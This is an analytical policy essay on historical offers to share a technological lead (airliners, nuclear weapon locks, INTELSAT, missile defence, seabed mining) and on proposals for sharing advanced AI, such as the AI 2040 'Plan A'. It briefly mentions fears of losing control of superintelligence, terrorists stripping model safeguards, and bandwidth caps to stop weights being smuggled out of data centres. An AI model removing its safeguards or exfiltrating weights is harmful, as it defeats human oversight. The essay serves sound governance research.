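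The month before, Adolf Berle, the American assistant secretary of state, had told a British diplomat that the United States would make aircraft available to other countries without discrimination. His *Memorandum of Conversation* (1944) records that he did not think the American "transient monopoly of planes" would amount to much, because others would catch up as fast as they could. Berle expected a short lead, as Bush and Conant had with the bomb, but he concluded that the United States could simply sell the aircraft and keep control of its airlines.

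The conference created an organisation that set technical standards and left governments to negotiate routes. Britain could bargain because it controlled landing sites that American airlines wanted, and the two countries settled most of their differences in an agreement at Bermuda in 1946. But Britain's position was weakening. It had kept Pan American out of its Atlantic landing sites until 1939, when the airline began using aircraft that could fly past them.

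### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. His officials also worried about an unauthorised Soviet launch, which could have killed as many Americans as a deliberate one. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American precautions in a public speech, partly to encourage Moscow to take similar ones.

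The United States shared the idea of a weapon lock but not the circuits. The Soviet Union could design, test and install its own lock without admitting Americans to its bases, relying on American parts or giving up any weapons. Its leaders had no reason to suspect a trick, since they wanted firm control over their own officers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared such technology. Ding emphasises trust and the complexity of the device. A country can explain the principle of a simple lock for a nuclear weapon in a speech. Engineers later built locks deep inside the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them, and explaining one of these could reveal how the warhead worked. Sharing them therefore required close technical cooperation, in which each side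 risked exposing secrets to the other. The transparency-security trade-off applied here too, and it affected the helper as well as the country receiving help.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States went much further with Russia. From 1991 Congress paid for safer railway wagons, armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, and better storage and accounting. American and Russian weapon scientists visited each other's laboratories. Russia badly needed the money, and the Americans feared stolen warheads more than improvements to Russian weapons.

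Cooperation with China was more limited. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn. In the 1990s American and Chinese laboratories worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, but Washington did not share its weapon locks. The contacts stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Work on civilian nuclear security later resumed, and the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though unofficial talks between experts continue.

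RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the Soviet case that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. The Chinese case suggests that such contact is easily lost, but it does not show whether complexity or distrust mattered more, because the United States was dealing with both a more complex technology and a government it trusted less than Russia's.

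### INTELSAT

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a worldwide communications satellite network with other countries. The United States was the only Western country that could launch such satellites, but it offered other countries part ownership in INTELSAT rather than keeping the network for itself and selling them telephone circuits. INTELSAT began in August 1964 with eleven members, according to COMSAT (1978), and launched its first satellite the following April.

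Members invested in proportion to the long-distance traffic they were expected to send, and their votes matched their investment. COMSAT began with 61%. New members could take up to 17% between them, reducing existing members' shares proportionally, so COMSAT's share could not fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%. COMSAT could block any important decision, but to pass one it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. It also managed the system, and American companies won most of the contracts.

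The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement required the members to work out a permanent arrangement, and negotiations opened in 1969. American position papers in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* covered procurement, finance, the ownership of inventions and benefits for developing countries. Under the permanent agreement of August 1971, each member's share was based on its use of the network. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and all but three of the governors, acting together, could overrule any member regardless of its share. COMSAT also lost its place as the system's permanent manager. The agreement's preamble opened investment and part ownership to every state in the International Telecommunication Union that wanted to take part (INTELSAT, 1971).

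The Americans had committed themselves to a negotiation in which they would probably lose control, and they kept that commitment. Wallace had wanted this kind of commitment, with a set date, in 1946. Giving up a majority on a satellite board was much easier than giving up bombs. COMSAT also needed other countries from the start, because an international telephone call requires a ground station at each end.

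Launches caused more trouble, because from 1965 American policy was to refuse help to countries that wanted to build a rival to INTELSAT's network. Members could own separate satellites, but they had to consult the organisation first and show that a separate international system would not significantly harm INTELSAT economically. When France and West Germany asked for American rockets to launch Symphonie, their communications satellite, the United States agreed only if they used it for experiments and not for a commercial service. European governments complained that they could not build a satellite industry if a competitor decided what they could launch.

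In 1973 the Europeans approved the Ariane rocket. France had already wanted an independent launcher, and the dispute over Symphonie helped it persuade the others. Ariane first flew in 1979 and launched a satellite for INTELSAT in 1983. The Europeans had kept using INTELSAT's shared network while they developed their own launcher, because the Americans would not share launches on acceptable terms.

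The Soviet Union, the other leading space power, never joined INTELSAT, which had 109 members by 1983. Its international telephone traffic was so small that it would have had almost no votes, and in 1971 it founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.

### Reagan's missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to find a way to shoot down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a shield would let the United States attack first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan answered that he would share the shield. He repeated the offer to Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985, and in a July 1986 letter he proposed a treaty under which the two countries would share the benefits of missile defence and eliminate their ballistic missiles.

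Reagan and Gorbachev discussed sharing missile defence again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy equipment, and that sharing missile defence would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the programme himself if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

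Reagan probably meant his offer to share missile defence, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt that it would happen. The shield did not exist, and Reagan would leave office long before it did. Neither his successor nor Congress would have to honour his promise unless a treaty required it. American export controls already kept much simpler technology out of the Soviet Union, and many of Reagan's own officials disliked the offer. Explaining the shield would also have weakened it, because anyone who knows how a missile defence distinguishes warheads from decoys can design better decoys.

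Reagan answered the last problem by saying that neither side would have ballistic missiles left to fire. He compared the shield to the gas masks that soldiers kept after governments banned poison gas. But the Soviet Union would have had to destroy its most important weapons while the United States developed a defence that Moscow could not yet inspect or copy. In the earlier calculation, the Soviet Union would have lost a great deal if the United States broke its promise, and there was only a small chance that the United States would keep it.

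Gorbachev wanted both countries to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement, although the two had come close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The following February Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the American programme as a condition for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, so the treaty they signed that December did not depend on Reagan's promise. Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global missile defence in January 1992, when Russia and the United States were no longer enemies, but the two countries never built one.

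### Compulsory transfer of seabed mining technology

In the 1970s several groups of companies, mostly from the United States, Western Europe and Japan, were developing machines to collect lumps of metal ore from the deep ocean floor. Developing countries feared that these companies would take the best sites before anyone else could compete. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, therefore created an International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise.

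A company that wanted a licence had to survey an area large enough for two mines. The Authority would reserve one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company also had to sell the Enterprise the technology it was using, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market. This duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

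In 1976 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had offered to help finance the Enterprise and to include technology transfer in the treaty if private companies were guaranteed access to sites. The Reagan administration later rejected the resulting convention, objecting to forced sales of technology, limits on production and the Authority's voting rules. The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany did not sign. Like Baruch in 1946, the developing countries had won a vote without the support of the countries they most needed, because several countries that owned the technology stayed out.

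In July 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments rewrote its mining rules and cancelled the compulsory transfer of technology. The Enterprise would have to obtain technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if that failed, the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to help. Britain and Germany then joined the convention. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has not approved the convention.

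The developing countries gave up less than it appears from the text. Metal prices were lower than the mining companies had hoped, nobody had begun commercial mining, and the Enterprise had never operated, so the right to buy the companies' machines was worth little in 1994. The rule on reserved sites survived, and small Pacific states such as Nauru later used it to sponsor exploration by foreign-owned companies, which brought their own equipment.

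### Why some of the offers worked

| Case | What the proposer offered | What the leader would keep | Could the recipient rely on it? | Did accepting mean giving something up? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Geneva | International ownership of large airliners, with League protection | No clear leader; states keep airfields and small aircraft | No; the League had no forces | Yes, national fleets of large airliners | Failed |
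| Aviation, Chicago | International ownership of the main routes | Its domestic airlines | Never tested | Yes, mainly for the United States | Failed; technical cooperation and aircraft sales instead |
| Weapon locks, Soviet Union and Russia | Ideas, then equipment for safer storage and transport | Warhead designs | Yes; Moscow could build and test its own locks | No | Largely succeeded |
| Weapon locks, China | Help with protecting nuclear material | The locks | No; contacts depended on politics | No | Limited, then interrupted |
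| INTELSAT | Part ownership and use of a network | Control at first, and launches | Yes for service, less so for launches | No, but limits on rival networks | Succeeded |
| Missile defence | A future shield | The right to develop it first | No | Yes, ballistic missiles | Failed |
| Seabed mining | Forced sale of technology | Its own mining sites | No; the main owners could stay out | No | Removed in 1994; reserved sites survived |

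The clearest successes were INTELSAT and weapon locks for the Soviet Union. Low stakes help explain INTELSAT's success, since a government that lost its satellite circuits could go back to undersea cables. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States helped the Soviet Union secure its nuclear warheads, while the owners of mining machinery refused to part with it even though it mattered much less to national security.

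Giving members a share of control also helped INTELSAT, especially because they could expect their share to grow. But shared control was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The Soviet Union had no say over American weapon locks and did not need one. The Atomic Development Authority and the French air unions would both have given other countries a share of control, and both failed.

The recipient's freedom to continue its own work fits the successes better. Moscow kept its weapons and designed its own locks, and the Europeans used the shared network while they built a rocket. Neither had to rely on an American promise for its security. Similarly, Atoms for Peace appealed to most of its customers because they had no weapons programme to give up. At Geneva and Reykjavik, by contrast, the recipient would have had to give up something valuable before it knew whether it would receive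 the protection.

The leader's own interest mattered just as much. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks, and its satellites were more useful if other countries built ground stations. It gained nothing comparable from handing over its air routes, and the mining companies gained nothing from equipping a competitor. Neither success required the United States to give up its lead at the start.

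## Proposals and practice in sharing advanced AI

American companies lead in advanced AI, Chinese companies are some months behind, and most countries have no developer near the front. A leader could share the means of making a model, the model itself, or access to it. To make a model, researchers devise algorithms, the methods for training and running it. Engineers then train the model on large amounts of data, using compute, meaning data centres full of specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model. Most users don't have the weights and instead send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model for them.

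### What an AI leader can hand over

| What the leader hands over | What the recipient can do with it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Income or finished products | Spend the money or use the product, while learning little about building AI | The leader, by stopping payments or supply |
| Use of a model | Work with it and build services on it, within the owner's rules | The company or its government, at once |
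| Compute | Train and run models of its own | Whoever controls the data centre; chips already delivered are hard to recover |
| Research results | Build similar models, given chips, data and skilled staff | Nobody |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the model, and strip out its safeguards | Nobody, once others have copies |
| A share in ownership and decisions | Vote on how the model is trained and used, and take part of the income | The members under their treaty, or a host country that seizes the data centres |

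*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "benefit sharing" to cover the sharing of resources, access and profits. The motives it lists include economic growth in poorer countries and technological independence. A country that leads in AI can also share for strategic reasons, for instance by offering benefits to countries that join a safety agreement.

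The options the leader prefers tend to be the worst for the recipient. A company that sells the use of a model can cut off a customer that misbehaves, but a government that runs its hospitals or army on the model has to worry about being cut off in an unrelated quarrel. Buyers of reactor fuel had the same worry. Sharing weights or research removes this dependence, but the leader can then no longer enforce a deal by threatening to withdraw what it shared.

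### Sharing income, access and compute

One way to share income is to tax the use of AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing tokens, the units of text that models process, points out that the chips and the leading companies are concentrated in a few rich countries. Those countries could set the tax rates and collect the money, and other countries would have to rent chips from them. A tax on AI would therefore share income between countries only if governments also agreed to divide the revenue.

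*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool member states' money to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to places that companies serve badly. More speculatively, countries could earn membership by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use, a bargain similar to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

"Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe named after Eisenhower's programme, adds a penalty for countries that do not join. As Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs such as chips to non-members. Hatz also reports two objections to such plans: a club of advanced states may deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, and rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks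 in one country's lead.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a closer partnership among American allies. The members would jointly buy a world-leading cluster of chips and use it to train a model. Users in member countries could send requests to the central project, or licensed national bodies could adapt the model and offer it at home. The licensed bodies would give each ally some control over how its citizens used the model, but the United States would still lead the arrangement.

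Public computing centres share the computing power needed to build AI. The United States has the National AI Research Resource, the European Union has a joint supercomputing programme, and Japan has a national AI cloud. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends building on these examples with centres that explicitly serve developing countries, partly funded by development banks and donors. A university with access to such a centre can train a model that no foreign company can switch off, though probably not one that rivals the best. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that, on the present course, billions of people, mostly outside the rich countries, may miss the benefits of AI.

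### A jointly owned laboratory

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, addresses how countries that build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together should organise the project. AGI here means AI that can do most of what people can. Writers on the subject usually take the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. Forethought prefers the satellite consortium INTELSAT because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or pure science.

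Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a detailed design. A small group of democratic countries would found the project and ban the training of comparable models anywhere else. Their votes would be proportional to their investment, with 52% for the United States. Several members would share control of the chips and weights so that no single government could take over the project. The author thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, which would let the members slow down when they needed to, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

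With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide any question that needed only a simple majority, whereas INTELSAT's American member had needed other members' support for important decisions. The allies' influence would therefore depend less on their votes than on their control over the chips and weights.

The proposal would share the American lead with allies. China would be excluded and face a monopoly run by its rivals. It would have to judge whether the benefits offered to non-members were worth more than its own programme, a choice similar to the one the Soviet Union faced in 1946.

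### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed proposal for sharing the lead with China itself. Written by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, it describes an imagined deal year by year. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives their estimate that something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening.

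The authors expect companies to automate AI research soon. Each generation of models would then speed up work on the next, a process they call an intelligence explosion, and would lead within months or years to superintelligence, AI that is better than humans at everything. They fear that people would lose control of it, or that whoever commanded it would gain irreversible power. In the story, the two governments prevent this in several steps:

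1. In 2029 they declare their data centres, and the world stops training new models for about six months.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, and move old and new chips into licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
3. Companies resume training under common limits, and almost all their research becomes public.
4. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
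5. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI as capable as the best human experts, and uses it to work out how to make stronger AI safe.
6. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it otherwise would have.

The plan relies on inspection because neither government trusts the other. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries could trace most chips because only a few companies design and make them, and because large data centres use as much electricity as a city. It estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

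### How the research would become public

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes how sharing would work. Ordinary data centres would run approved models for customers, while companies could train models and run experiments only in separate research centres. These centres would keep their information in three databases. The first, closed to all humans, would hold the weights and some of the training data. The second would hold the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning, and people could request anything in it. The third would be a public record of everything that left the centre.

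Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the company's own staff. A foreign competitor could therefore test the leader's model and study how the leader trained it, without holding a copy.

To protect the weights, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for shares of that capacity. The time needed to smuggle the weights out over the network would depend on their size. Alexander writes that it would take decades, but at the full rate a one-terabyte file, enough for a trillion one-byte numbers, would leave in less than 12 days. A file would have to be about 630 terabytes to take twenty years. For smaller models, the protection would come mainly from other people using most of the capacity and from the public record of all outgoing data.

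The authors compared this arrangement with stricter ones and made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak from each.

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved; researchers may come and go | About 47% |
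| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors stay inside | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing, because there is no new research to see | Not applicable |

If these guesses are right, publishing nearly all research would give away only moderately more than trying to filter it, because researchers carry ideas out in their heads. The proposal accepts the extra leakage because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. With open research, independent experts could check companies' safety claims, and a company would gain little by racing to find an algorithm that its competitors would see immediately.

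Plan A does not publish model weights. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario, gives two reasons: secret projects could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could remove the safeguards and ask the model for help with biological weapons.

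Plan A would share research with everyone but leave most decisions to the United States and China. Alexander describes other countries as observers who barely have a vote. Those that join and follow the rules would get data centres on their territory, use of the models and a share of future income.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so a country that broke the deal could race much faster than before. The paper proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips might also be designed to stop working without regular permission from the rival. If the deal collapsed, each country would return to roughly the computing power it had before.

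Under Plan A, the country that is behind would keep the leader's published algorithms even if the deal failed, because the knowledge could not be returned. This is the reverse of 1946, when a failed deal would have left the leader better off.

In the earlier calculation for the commitment problem, V (the gain from a deal that holds) was 10, A (the value of refusing) was 4 and L (the loss from a broken deal) was 6, so joining made sense only if the deal had at least a 62.5% chance of holding. If China would instead come out of a broken deal 2 points better off, L is −2 and the threshold falls to 25%. If China also expects to catch up by itself, so that A is 8, the threshold rises to 75%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Plan A protects the laggard well against a broken promise and is much less effective at persuading it to join if it is confident of catching up alone.

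### Would either government sign?

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms that would attract China (access to the algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the front) are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The plan does not dispute that the terms would be hard to accept in the US. It predicts opposition from the leading AI companies, whose advantage rests on secret algorithms, and from much of the US executive branch.

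Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens the country that owns it. Nuclear weapons were very unlikely to go off by themselves, and a president could not use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks an American government has reason to fear both dangers from superintelligence, so a deal would protect the United States from its own technology as well as from China's. This is a better motive than generosity, and the leader's own interest was important in the earlier cases where sharing worked. But it would persuade only a government that shared the fear. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who does not believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and finds the scenario implausible. Mowshowitz disagrees with him but accepts that anyone who holds this view should oppose the plan.

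China might also decide that it does not need a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and questions whether its leaders would accept such intrusive inspection to avoid a defeat they did not expect. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both governments have to want the deal at the same time.

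The same essay objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. Apart from such bargaining, the only sanction is to destroy the other side's data centres, and a government might use that power in a dispute unrelated to AI. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. Acheson made a similar point in 1946, arguing that voting rules could not restrain a great power. Even so, an agreed procedure could settle the many smaller disputes before they reached the two presidents.

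### The danger of stored-up computing power

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, supports the basic idea of a slowdown but thinks Plan A could make a breakdown much worse. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

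| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

Mutually assured destruction would then have to work within days or hours. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation so quickly, or that a government would act on it. The threat of retaliation, which deters both sides from firing nuclear weapons, could also deter a government from attacking a cheating rival's data centres, because it would lose its own too. To stop the rival from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s would make up much of the economy.

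Davidson would initially freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. But better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and he is unsure which approach is safer.

He also worries about how strong China would be after a collapse. By his figures, it would have one-tenth of America's computing power if both sides destroyed their new data centres, and more than half if they did not. Either way, it would know nearly everything the Americans knew about algorithms, which he thinks could help it win the race that followed.

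### Openness and state power

Some critics want much less openness. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that people could build superintelligence on modest hardware without inspectors noticing. He proposed that only researchers with security clearances should share advanced findings, and that American and Chinese officials should work in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would stop the two governments from secretly using the same algorithm. Restricting knowledge to two governments keeps it from terrorists and smaller states, but does not help the two governments trust each other.

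Others fear the monitoring itself. The policy researcher Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks the plan would give governments tools for repression while guarding mainly against abuses by companies. The paper answers that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that publishing the research would let the public and other countries see it too.

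Their answer is convincing for research but not for ordinary use. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan would guarantee full privacy, with no stored records, on computing power equal to at most 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, while services without that guarantee could use the equivalent of up to 100 billion. If people come to rely on AI for business, politics and private advice, governments could read nearly all of those exchanges. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so this problem looks easier to fix than enforcement.

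Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a complete halt, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubts it would work as written, because he expects that people and AI systems working together would reach wrong answers about safety and then proceed. But he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

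### What companies and governments share now

Current sharing is far more limited. AI companies once published much of their best research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses on it. The leading companies now keep their most valuable methods secret and sell access to their models.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised Plan A for rejecting the idea that safety means keeping the best models for "labs, government, and chosen partners". Restricted release can give defenders time to prepare for dangerous abilities, but the company decides which countries and organisations get that time. The users it selects receive neither the weights nor a say in the next decision about access.

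Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have gone further by publishing the weights of some of their models. A foreign company or government can download such a model, adapt it and keep using it even if relations with China break down. It still needs chips to run the model, and it may not learn how the developer trained it. The developers can win users abroad without supplying the computing power.

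American policy has concentrated on selling access and chips to friendly countries. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. Buyers would receive working systems, and in some cases the chips themselves, but would depend on American companies for replacements and new models. The plan also aimed to give American researchers more use of privately owned computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource. The government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

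In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He said AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. The proposal did not commit any Chinese company to hand over its best model or its training methods.

The United States and China share less with each other than with their partners. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. They have exchanged research and worked on common definitions of technical terms. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a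 Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks and prepare ways to verify them. Both governments could do this without sharing their models, chips or algorithms.

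## How far the atomic record applies to an AI lead

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history, and many critics think this is a mistake. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and collected the main objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is software, which is hard to detect. Private companies develop it, experts disagree about its dangers, and nobody can say how fast it will advance. The critics she cites include Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart.

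Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history offers a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, examples of bold proposals that governments took seriously, and warnings about what failed. She is right that the vocabulary and the proposals can be useful even if the technologies differ. The warnings need more care, because a plan that failed in 1946 is likely to fail again only if the causes of its failure remain.

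### How long an AI lead lasts

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American nuclear test to the first Soviet one. An AI lead has no such clear beginning or end. Researchers estimate its length by giving many models the same tests and working out how long the trailing side took to reach a score the leader already had.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

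Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each ran their own tests on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking ability, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well.

| Lead | Length | Source |
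|---|---|---|
| United States over the Soviet Union in atomic bombs | 49 months | Dates of the first tests |
| One leading American AI company over another, early 2026 | Two to eight weeks | Epoch AI |
| Closed models over the best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Closed models over the best American open-weight model, same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| American models over Chinese ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
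| American models over DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model | About 8 months | CAISI |
| American models over GLM-5.2 in general ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Closed models over GLM-5.2 in hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the longer figure may be more realistic. All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released.

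The lead can be much larger in one ability than in another. Raschka put Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind when its weights came out. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Summary scores can hide such differences. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, but that figure doesn't show how long the gap would take to close or what the better model can do that the other cannot.

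Among American companies, the leader changes often. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was ahead on 5 February 2026, Google passed it two weeks later, and OpenAI regained the lead two weeks after that, though the differences were smaller than the margin of error. In October, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored higher on another index than the leading models from OpenAI and Google, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company might therefore lose its lead before others respond to its offer to share it.

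### When a treaty takes longer than the lead

The UN commission that the United States, Britain and Canada proposed in November 1945 first met seven months later, a delay as long as the average Chinese lag in AI. INTELSAT began about two years after the American law that led to it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work more than three years after Eisenhower's speech.

Suppose the laggard stays seven months behind and a treaty body opens two years after talks begin. Seven months into the talks, the laggard can build models as good as those the leader had at the start. When the body opens, the laggard can do everything the leader could do at month 17 of the talks. A body created to guard or distribute a particular model would have nothing left to do. It would have to deal with things that outlast any one model, such as chips, data centres and rules for future models.

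The American atomic monopoly would end as soon as another country built a bomb, but an AI leader can stay seven months ahead for years. A short lag therefore gives the leader less reason to bargain quickly than a forecast of a Soviet bomb in four years gave the United States. A seven-month lead also matters more when progress is faster. If AI systems made the leader's research ten times faster, it could make almost six years' progress at the earlier pace in that time. It would then have much more to share, though its reasons for sharing would be less obvious.

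A country that leads in AI should not count on secrecy to preserve its advantage while it decides whether to share it. Hatz reports that Toby Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project that the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Ord was arguing against leaving AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. The same reasoning applies to a government that plans to negotiate only once its lead is decisive.

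### Chips compared with ore

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan started with uranium ore, and the nearest equivalent in AI is chips. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Their supply is easier to control than that of ore, because uranium turned out to be common, while a country short of chips has to build an industry to make them.

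A shortage of chips slows a country's AI development but does not necessarily stop it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the model that CAISI placed about six months behind the best American ones. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) argues that China stays close despite its shortage of compute because its AI industry is open, with most laboratories publishing their models. Controlling chips may therefore be like controlling ore, which was better at limiting the size and speed of a rival's programme than at preventing one.

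Sastry and colleagues also point out where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Model weights have no close nuclear parallel, because a country has to obtain them only once, whereas it needed more fissile material for every bomb.

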